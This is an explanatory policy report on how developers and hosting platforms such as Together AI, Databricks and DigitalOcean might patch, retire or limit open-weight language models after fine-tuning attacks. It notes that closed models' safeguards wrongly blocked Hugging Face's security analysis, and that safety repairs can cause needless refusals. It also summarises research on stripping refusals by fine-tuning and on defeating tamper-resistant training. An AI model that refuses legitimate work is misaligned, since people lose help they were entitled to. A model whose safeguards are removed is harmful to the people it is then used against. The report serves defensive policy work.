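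Even users who want a fix may struggle to recognise one. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, examined 52,227 language models and found 148 naming practices. They also found that 40.87% of the changes to weight files were not reflected in either the models' names or their documentation. Some developers used major and minor version numbers, as software makers do, but the kinds of change did not differ significantly between the two. A user therefore can't tell from the number 1.1 whether a release repairs a safety flaw or corrects a settings file.

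The 52,227 models came from 299 base models, an average of about 175 each. A developer that repaired one of these base models would leave its derived models unrepaired, and other people hold many of those.

In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) studied software that relies on open models. They compared consecutive releases of 323 open-source projects on GitHub, 4,988 releases in total, to see how often the projects changed their models and their software libraries (packages of code written by others).

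| | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of consecutive releases with a change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Share of changes that were additions | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Share that were removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Share that replaced one with another | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Share that were version updates | Not counted | 38.9% |

Projects changed their libraries nearly three times as often as their models. When they changed models, they mostly added new ones and kept the old ones. Only 23 of the 451 release lines (series of successive versions of a project) ever replaced one model with another. This is bad for safety repairs, because a project that adds a better model but keeps the weak one is still exposed to the weak one.

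The study is limited evidence about fine-tuning attacks. It compared the models that projects named in their code, so it would miss new weights published under an old name. Projects most often added a version of BERT, an older language model that analyses text and doesn't hold conversations, which means many of these projects used models with no refusals to lose. The reasons developers gave are still suggestive. Of 328 model changes with a recorded reason, 12 were responses to the retirement of a model or feature and 11 to an update by its maker. Safety is not among the five main groups of reasons, which range from adding new functions to saving computing power.

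### A patch small enough to send to everyone

Some users put off updates because a new model is a large download and may behave differently in ways unrelated to the fix. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid these problems with a patch that does not change the model's weights.

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers before processing it. The patch consists of 50 extra lists, which the software places in front of everything the user types. They work like an instruction, except that training chooses the numbers, which need not correspond to any words. The developer makes the patch as follows:

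1. Choose a safer model as a reference, and collect its answers to a set of prompts.
2. Train the 50 lists so that the flawed model, with the lists in front of its input, reproduces those answers. The flawed model's own weights stay fixed.
3. Train the lists again on pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, so that the model comes to prefer the safe one.

For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the patch consists of 50 lists of 4,096 numbers, or 204,800 parameters, which is about 0.003% of the model. It is 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for the full model. Over an ordinary broadband connection, a user could download the patch in under a second but would need about 19 minutes to download a new model. Training the patch took 1.7 hours on one graphics processor, so a developer could have a patch ready on the day it learned of an attack.

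The most relevant test imitates an accident that can happen to honest users. Arif and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on ordinary, harmless instructions, after which the models would answer most harmful requests. The researchers then sent each model 320 harmful requests and used a separate safety model to judge the answers. The table gives the share of requests that produced an unsafe answer.

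| Model | No patch | Written safety instruction | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% |

A rate of zero on all three models is remarkable and calls for some caution. Perplexity, a rough test of fluency that measures how unexpected a text is to another language model, rose from about 2 to about 9 (lower is better). The patched models' scores also match those of their reference models to four decimal places, which is hard to explain unless each pair gave almost the same answers or the table contains an error. Arif and colleagues do not report how often the patched models refused harmless requests in this test. Such refusals are a common side effect of safety repairs.

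Their other results are less impressive. In a test of abusive language, they generated 25 answers to each prompt and measured the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic answer. The patch reduced this share from 99.2% to 12.5% for Llama 2, but only from 98.3% to 45.8% for Llama 3.

Patches also interfered with each other. In a separate experiment on Llama 2, a patch against toxicity cut the share of prompts with toxic answers from 100% to 43%. When the researchers trained a second patch against gender bias and used both together, the share rose to 83%. With a single patch trained on both problems in turn, it was 58%. A developer that has to respond to one attack after another therefore can't keep adding patches the way a software company does. It would have to retrain and retest the whole patch each time.

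The patch is still a good remedy for an honest user who installs it. Someone whose chatbot has lost its refusals by accident could restore many of them in seconds and remove the patch if it caused trouble. But the patch leaves the weights unchanged, so it only works when the user chooses to load it. The same Mistral model gives unsafe answers to 70% of the requests without the 4.71 MB file and to none of them with it. Arif and colleagues list easy removal among the method's advantages, and they don't claim that it would stop an attacker who controls the model. Filters released alongside open weights have the same weakness, and Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable. Tamper-resistant training would make the protection harder to remove, but only if the first version the developer releases already has it.

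### Who benefits from an update

Software companies can usually rely on users to install security fixes, because a security flaw mainly endangers the people who run the program. Companies can also display warnings or block the program from starting until the user updates it. Zingg and colleagues point out that the victims of model misuse, by contrast, are usually people who have never used the model. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon is not endangered by a model that provides it, and has good reason to keep that version.

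Suppose 1,000 people have copies of a weak model, 10 of them intend to misuse it, and 950 install the developer's repair. If the repair fixed a security hole in an ordinary program, it would cut the number of exposed users by 95%. With the model, the 10 misusers are all among the 50 people who didn't update, so misuse doesn't fall at all.

Honest users who install a patch do not hinder attackers who run their own copy of a model, as Zingg and colleagues conclude, but they can hinder other attackers. A business that updates the open model behind its public chatbot protects its customers and also stops people who lack the skill or hardware to run a model themselves from misusing the chatbot. Users whose own fine-tuning weakened the model could also be harmed, so they should want the patch too. Developers therefore have good reason to publish patches for old versions, as long as they don't count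 them as protection against deliberate misuse.

An attacker will move to the new version only if it suits their purpose better. If the new model is more capable and its safeguards are as easy to remove as before, replacing the old one is counterproductive because it gives the attacker a stronger tool. Murphy and colleagues' results on closed models suggest that this could happen, since several newer models were easier to attack than the ones they replaced.

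### What the law can order

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, but not separately for the models inside them. Withdrawing a system means preventing a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recalling one means trying to get it back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. If the same definitions apply to models, a developer could comply with a withdrawal order by deleting its download page and asking hosts and sharing sites to do the same, but it could do much less about a recall. A car maker can write to the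 registered owners of a faulty car, most of whom want it fixed, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has no list of who holds copies and no way to disable them. It could publish a warning and offer a replacement, which might satisfy the law because the definition depends on what a measure aims to do, but the downloaded copies would still work.

Article 93 is therefore useful mainly for slowing the spread of a model. It may also lead developers to test more carefully before release, because they could face an order they cannot fully carry out. However, Zingg and colleagues note that the Act sometimes reduces developers' duties when they release a model under an open-source licence, which could mean less scrutiny at the only stage when it can prevent a release. This relief does not apply to models the Act classes as posing systemic risk, so developers of the most capable open models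 keep their full duties.

### The case for open weights

Irrevocable release also has defenders, and one of their strong arguments is that old models matter less as better ones appear. Nobody planning a serious cyberattack today would choose Llama 2, for example. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers can speed up this shift by releasing a safer, more attractive replacement for a harmful model.

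Newer models make an old released model less dangerous for some harms than for others. In cyberattacks, attackers compete with defenders who have newer models, so an old model loses much of its value. Instructions for making a poison remain just as dangerous when better models exist. Fraud is somewhere in between, since a model that could write a convincing email in 2024 still can.

Open weights also let outsiders find and repair weaknesses. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that much of what researchers know about attacks on language models came from open models and later helped with closed ones. University researchers tested tamper-resistant training and the prefix patch on open models, and could hardly have tested them on closed ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used AI to analyse a July 2026 break-in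 to its servers by OpenAI's agents. The safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the analysis as an attack and blocked it, so the company also used open models.

That month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Some signatories have a commercial interest in the matter, but the Hugging Face episode supports their point. Zingg and colleagues still think the balance currently favours attackers, because anyone can exploit a weakness at once, while a repair is expensive and attackers can keep using the unrepaired model. This seems right for deliberate misuse, but openness probably helps more than it hurts when a weakness harms a model's own users.

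A third argument is that nobody can take an open model away from the people who rely on it. Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 through OpenAI will lose their models in January 2027. Governments can cut off access too. Zingg and colleagues mention that US export controls temporarily restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A hospital or government office running an open model on its own machines faces neither risk because, like an attacker, it has its own copy of the weights.

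Closed weights can leak. In February 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted its weights on a public forum. A vendor has no more control over leaked copies than an open developer has over released ones. But vendors can work to prevent leaks, and most closed models have not publicly leaked, so the risk of leaks is a reason to improve security at closed companies, not to regard release as harmless.

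### Precautions before release

A developer that can't correct a model after release has to do all its safety work before anyone downloads the weights, while a closed vendor can spread that work over the model's life. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rated the available precautions and considered curating the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and full-access audits among the most important. In a full-access audit, the auditors can modify the weights as well as send prompts. The researchers call the ratings their best guesses and expect that further research could change them.

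A full-access audit suits open weights because it tests the model that attackers will have. The auditors remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, then measure what the model can do. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning cannot raise a model's abilities beyond a ceiling set by its original training, which makes such an audit more practicable. If the developer would not be willing to publish the model without any safeguards, it should not release the weights, because doing so may amount to publishing that model. However, auditors can use only the attacks they know about, and Casper and colleagues report that no existing test framework covers the full range of attacks.

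Staged release gives the developer more time to find problems before the weights are public. The developer offers the model to a small group first, then to the public through its own platform, and publishes the weights only if no serious problems emerge. Until then, it can still patch the model or shut it down. One of the stages can be a fine-tuning service. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer planning to publish the weights would usually not want to screen the training data, because it needs to see how people would misuse the model once nobody is checking. Attackers would then have little reason to disguise their data, so the misuse would be easier to study.

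Some intermediate forms of release let the developer keep some control permanently. In a split deployment, users run most of the model themselves, but some of its layers stay on the developer's server, so the developer can end access by switching the server off. Constantly exchanging data with the server slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if there are only a few. The developer can also encrypt the model so that only they can prepare inputs for it, but current methods work only for models with up to tens of millions of parameters, and even small language models have billions. Casper and colleagues don't count either of these as an open-weight release, since users can't run the whole model independently, but see both as possible steps toward one.

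Staged release can miss attacks because no one can predict when they will be found. Qi and colleagues published their attack about two months after OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning, so a three-month trial would have revealed it. Kuo and colleagues published their attacks on tamper-resistant models in May 2026, well over a year after researchers proposed TAR, and no developer is likely to wait that long. Open models have typically lagged the best closed ones by six to 12 months, so even three months is a long delay for a developer trying to catch up. A developer should therefore decide before the first stage which findings would stop the release, while it is under less pressure to publish.

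## Versions and retirement dates for open models on hosting platforms

Nobody can recall released weights, but many people use open models through a host instead of downloading them, and the host chooses which version to run and for how long. On its own platform, a host can do most of what a closed vendor can do, and hosts already retire models much faster than OpenAI does. They could retire models the same way after a fine-tuning attack, although this would achieve less when anyone can get the weights elsewhere.

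### Together AI's rules

Together AI hosts open models in two ways. On its shared service, called serverless, many customers use the same copy of a model and pay by the token. On a dedicated endpoint, a customer rents machines that run a model for that customer alone, and usually pays by the minute.

When a developer publishes a better version of a model, Together AI classifies it as either an upgrade or a new model. An upgrade comes from the same line of models and behaves much like the old version, with changes such as bug fixes or safety tuning. Together AI gives three days' notice of an upgrade, then redirects requests for the old version to the new one. A new model differs substantially in its abilities, price or behaviour. Together AI runs it alongside the old model for two weeks, then removes the old one without redirecting requests, so customers have to switch themselves.

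Three days is much shorter than OpenAI's six months, and a redirect moves even the customers who ignore their email. But the policy also lists "safety policy or system prompt changes that noticeably affect outputs" among the signs of a new model. A repair that barely changes the model's ordinary answers therefore reaches customers in three days, while a more drastic one takes two weeks and depends on customers to act. A model with TAR, which lost most of its ability at school mathematics, would count as new. The rule is sensible because customers need time to test a model that behaves differently, and it gives developers a reason to keep the side effects of a repair small.

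Together AI applies the categories loosely. One of its five listed redirects sends requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to one with 14 billion. But according to Together AI's *Changelog* (2026), the company simply removed DeepSeek V4 Pro on 27 August and told customers to use `DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813`, which it had added ten days earlier and which looks like an upgrade. Four of the five redirects also lead to models that Together AI lists as removed from the shared service, so either the list is out of date or those requests now fail. A redirect to a repaired model protects customers only while the host keeps that model running.

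After a redirect, customers can still use the old version on dedicated endpoints. This helps a customer whose product has stopped working, but after an attack it would leave the weak version available to anyone willing to rent the machines. Together AI could withdraw that version too, because its policy allows it to remove models from on-demand dedicated endpoints with two or three weeks' notice.

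### Other hosts and their reasons

Three other companies that host open models publish similar rules, in Baseten's *Deprecation*, Databricks' *AI models maintenance policy* and DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy*.

| Host | Notice before removal | What happens to reserved machines | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | 3 days before a redirect, otherwise 2 or 3 weeks | Often keep running the old model | None for individual models |
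| Baseten | About 2 weeks | Customers can ask to move the old weights there | Stronger models are available |
| Databricks | 30 or 90 days | Lose the model too, sometimes much later | Popularity, production use and a suitable replacement |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | The published dates cover only the shared service | Better speed and accuracy in newer models |

Databricks gives the most notice but also retires models most completely. Once it retires a model from both its shared service and its reserved capacity, customers can't get it from Databricks at all. The two dates can be far apart. For example, Databricks retired Llama 2 70B from the shared service in October 2024 and from reserved capacity 16 months later, in February 2026. It also gives customers a database query that lists which of their projects use a retired model and who owns each one. A large company would need something similar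 after an attack, since its security staff may not know which teams depend on the weak version.

None of these policies lists a safety weakness as grounds for retirement, and none of the published lists gives one as the reason for a removal. Together AI has removed more than 200 models from its shared service since August 2024 without giving a reason for any, so safety may have played a part in some cases. But the removals look commercial, because they tend to come in batches and affect older models that few customers still want.

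### Retiring the guard models

Hosts also retire models that are used to protect other models. Llama Guard is a family of small models from Meta that classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe. A business can run one alongside its chatbot and block whatever it flags. Together AI removed Llama Guard 4 from its shared service on 25 August 2026, and its on-demand dedicated endpoints don't support the model. It had already removed the four earlier Llama Guard models on its list, so no version remains on the shared service.

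When a host retires a guard model, customers who use it as a filter lose the one remedy that automatically covers models already tuned. They have to find another filter or run one on their own machines, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard models. Until they do, their chatbot may stop working or, if the software treats an error as approval, carry on without a filter. Hosts judge models by demand, which will always be low for a filter that only cautious customers use. It would be better for hosts to give longer notice before retiring guard models than other models, and to name a replacement each time.

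### The remaining routes to gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two gpt-oss models, shows how little one host's retirement changes. On 1 September 2026 Together AI announced that it would leave the shared service, and it removed the model on 15 September. These routes remained:

- **A dedicated endpoint at Together AI.** The company still supports gpt-oss-20b there.
- **Tuning at Together AI.** The company promotes its tuning service for the model and hasn't included it among the base models it has dropped.
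- **Other hosts' shared services.** ModelIndex.ai's *gpt-oss-20b API Pricing & Speed*, a price comparison, listed 12 providers on 5 November. The cheapest charged $0.004 per million tokens sent to the model and $0.017 per million tokens it wrote.
- **Tuning at other hosts.** AWS and Nebius, another cloud host, both list the model for tuning.
- **Download.** In August 2026 OpenAI was still directing users to the weights on Hugging Face, and there is no sign that it has withdrawn them.

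Retirement dates at other hosts were unrelated to Together AI's. According to Doubleword's *GPT-OSS-20B*, that company retired the model on 30 October, and DigitalOcean retired it on 10 November. In June, according to AWS's *gpt-oss-20b*, Amazon committed only to keeping the model on Bedrock until at least 5 August 2026 and set no end date. OpenAI could not have set a common date, because it has never served the model through its own API. It describes other people's deployments as "self-managed" and doesn't offer support for them.

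Downloading is the most important route to an open model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had 7.4 million downloads in one month in spring 2026, according to its Hugging Face page. It runs in 16 GB of memory, and users can tune it on consumer hardware. Its main weight files total about 14 GB, which takes about 20 minutes to download over an ordinary broadband connection. Even if every host dropped the model, anyone who had downloaded it could keep using and tuning it on a good home computer.

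### What happens to customers' tuned models

Hosts can drop a base model from their tuning service and their shared service on different dates. Together AI removed more than 100 entries from its tuning list on 29 July 2026, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which Qi and colleagues had stripped of its refusals with 10 examples in 2023. The model had left the shared service in August 2024, but customers could still tune it until about 33 months after the attack became public. That is close to the three years for GPT-3.5 at OpenAI, and the date again seems unrelated to the attack.

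Customers keep the models they have already tuned. When Together AI closed MiniMax M3 to new training on 3 November 2026, it told customers their existing training resources would keep running and they could still download their checkpoints (saved versions of a tuned model).

Improvements to a host's training, like safety patches, don't reach models that customers have already fine-tuned. In August 2026 Together AI improved training quality for 13 base models and told customers who wanted the benefit to start a new job with the same data.

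Some patches may also be harder to apply at a host. Since October 2026, Together AI has let customers write their own training code, choosing the learning rate and what the training rewards. Such a host would have to remove some of that control to impose limits like Google's minimum learning rate.

#### Why export ends revocation

A host can disable a tuned model as easily as OpenAI could if the model runs only on the host's machines, but it can't disable copies that customers have downloaded. For adapter jobs at Together AI, the default download is the merged version, which runs without the host, and customers can also download earlier checkpoints. Stanford RCpedia presents the ability to download models as an advantage over OpenAI's service, because customers can share their models freely and other people can reproduce their results.

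A 300 MB adapter downloads in under half a minute on the same broadband connection, so a host has very little time to revoke it. The host would have to find the attack before the customer downloads the adapter, and the auditing agents that Egler and colleagues tested missed many attacks even when they had access to the whole training file.

Unlike the model's developer, the host knows who its customers are and which base model each of them tuned. It can therefore warn them even after they have taken their models elsewhere, and it can offer honest customers a repair or a new tuning job.

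### Designing a retirement policy for attacks

None of these hosts has a retirement procedure that a fine-tuning attack would trigger. A useful procedure would need five elements, and hosts or vendors already have something similar to most of them, though usually for other reasons.

| Element | Benefit | Cost to customers | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice of the weak version | Reaches people who run their own copies | Unwelcome attention for products built on it | Hosts publish retirement dates without safety reasons |
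| Minimum safe version | Moves customers who do nothing | Little time to test changed answers | Together AI's redirects |
| Coverage of dedicated endpoints and adapters | Reaches the machines where tuned models run | Tuning and testing again | Databricks retires reserved capacity; OpenAI retires tuned models with their base |
| Limits on export | Keeps revocation possible | Loss of control over a model they paid for | Closed vendors such as OpenAI |
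| Agreement among hosts | Makes it harder to switch to another host | Less choice of models | Hosts follow closed vendors' dates |

The notice should identify the affected version and the version that fixes it, and describe the harm without explaining the method. Attackers could use it to find out which model to look for, but they can usually learn that from the published research. Hosts would need a few days' private warning beforehand to prepare their redirects.

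Setting a minimum safe version is hard because someone has to show that the replacement is safer. When Together AI retired gpt-oss-20b, it recommended a Qwen model from a different developer. DigitalOcean recommended gpt-oss-120b, which comes from the same family and may well share the same weaknesses. Neither company claimed that its recommended model would resist fine-tuning attacks better, and newer models often don't. A host should therefore run the new attack on both versions before it forces users to switch. This needn't be expensive, since the attacks cost little to run.

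Extending the retirement to dedicated endpoints would remove the main place where customers run tuned models at Together AI. Since a redirect can't move tuned models, the host would need to set a retirement date, stop new tuning jobs immediately and help customers tune again, perhaps by rerunning their old jobs on the repaired model at its own expense. The rule would also have to cover uploads, because Together AI lets customers bring in models they have tuned elsewhere, and a ban based on a model's name would miss a copy with a different name.

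**Limits on export** would burden honest customers the most. Together AI's *Models / OpenAI* advertises "complete model ownership" of the gpt-oss models, including use on machines with no internet connection. A hospital might choose the service for this reason. Together AI also lets customers tune some base models that it can't run on dedicated endpoints, and customers can use those tuned models outside the training service only by exporting them.

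As a milder limit, the host could block downloads of a tuned model until it passes a safety test, much as OpenAI and Microsoft test tuned models before their first use. The test would catch crude attacks and many accidents, but not a model with a secret trigger. For a small model such as gpt-oss-20b, even this limit seems hardly worth the inconvenience as a defence against attackers, who can do the training at home. It makes more sense for very large models, which few people can train without a host.

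Hosts already agree loosely on retirement dates for closed models, because the vendor sets a date and others follow. DigitalOcean says it may adjust its notice periods to match those of vendors such as OpenAI, and it retired o1 and o3-mini on 26 October 2026, three days after OpenAI's own date. Databricks lists GPT-5 mini for retirement on 11 December, the same day as OpenAI. No vendor set a date for gpt-oss-20b, and three hosts retired it on different dates spread over eight weeks.

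The developer of an open model could fill this gap by announcing a date after which it advises hosts to stop serving a version. It couldn't enforce the date under a licence like Apache 2.0, but large hosts have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with developers, since they want to offer new models at launch. Smaller hosts have less to lose by ignoring the advice and could pick up customers who leave the large ones. This seems the most promising of the five elements to try first, since it requires only a public statement from the developer.

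### Who would stay and who would move

An attack-triggered policy would help customers who stay with their host. A business that runs a public chatbot on a shared service would get the repaired model within days, and the model's safeguards would then apply to people trying to misuse the chatbot. Customers who had accidentally weakened their own tuned models would find out. The policy would also stop abuse on the platform by anyone who hadn't prepared for the change.

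A determined attacker could move to another host or, if every host retired the model, to rented machines. Together AI also rents out clusters of graphics processors, on which customers install their own software. An attacker who lost an endpoint there might be able to run the same model on its rented machines, unless its retirement policy covered those too.

How much trouble this causes the attacker depends on the size of the model. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. For a model with one trillion parameters at one byte each:

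- Memory for the weights: 1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1,000 GB, or about 1 TB
- Accelerators with 80 GB of memory each: 1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, so 13

The model also needs working memory for each request, so 13 is a minimum. Few people own 13 such accelerators, but an attacker can rent them. At an assumed $3 an hour each, they would cost $39 an hour, or about $940 a day. This would deter a curious teenager and most petty criminals, who would also struggle to set up the software. It wouldn't stop an organised criminal group or a government, and even an individual with some skill could afford to rent them for an afternoon.

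The hardware needed to run these models is also shrinking. Many hosts now store each weight in half a byte, which cuts the total to 500 GB and the number of accelerators to seven. Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta's 816-billion-parameter open-weight model runs on two linked Mac Studio desktop computers. Meta gave the model extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when people run it themselves, which suggests that the company expects them to.

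Hosts therefore have the most leverage over the largest models and almost none over models like gpt-oss-20b. Fortunately, the largest open models also tend to be the most capable, so a dangerous attack would most likely involve them. A host that can prepare emergency retirement plans for only a few models should start with the largest.
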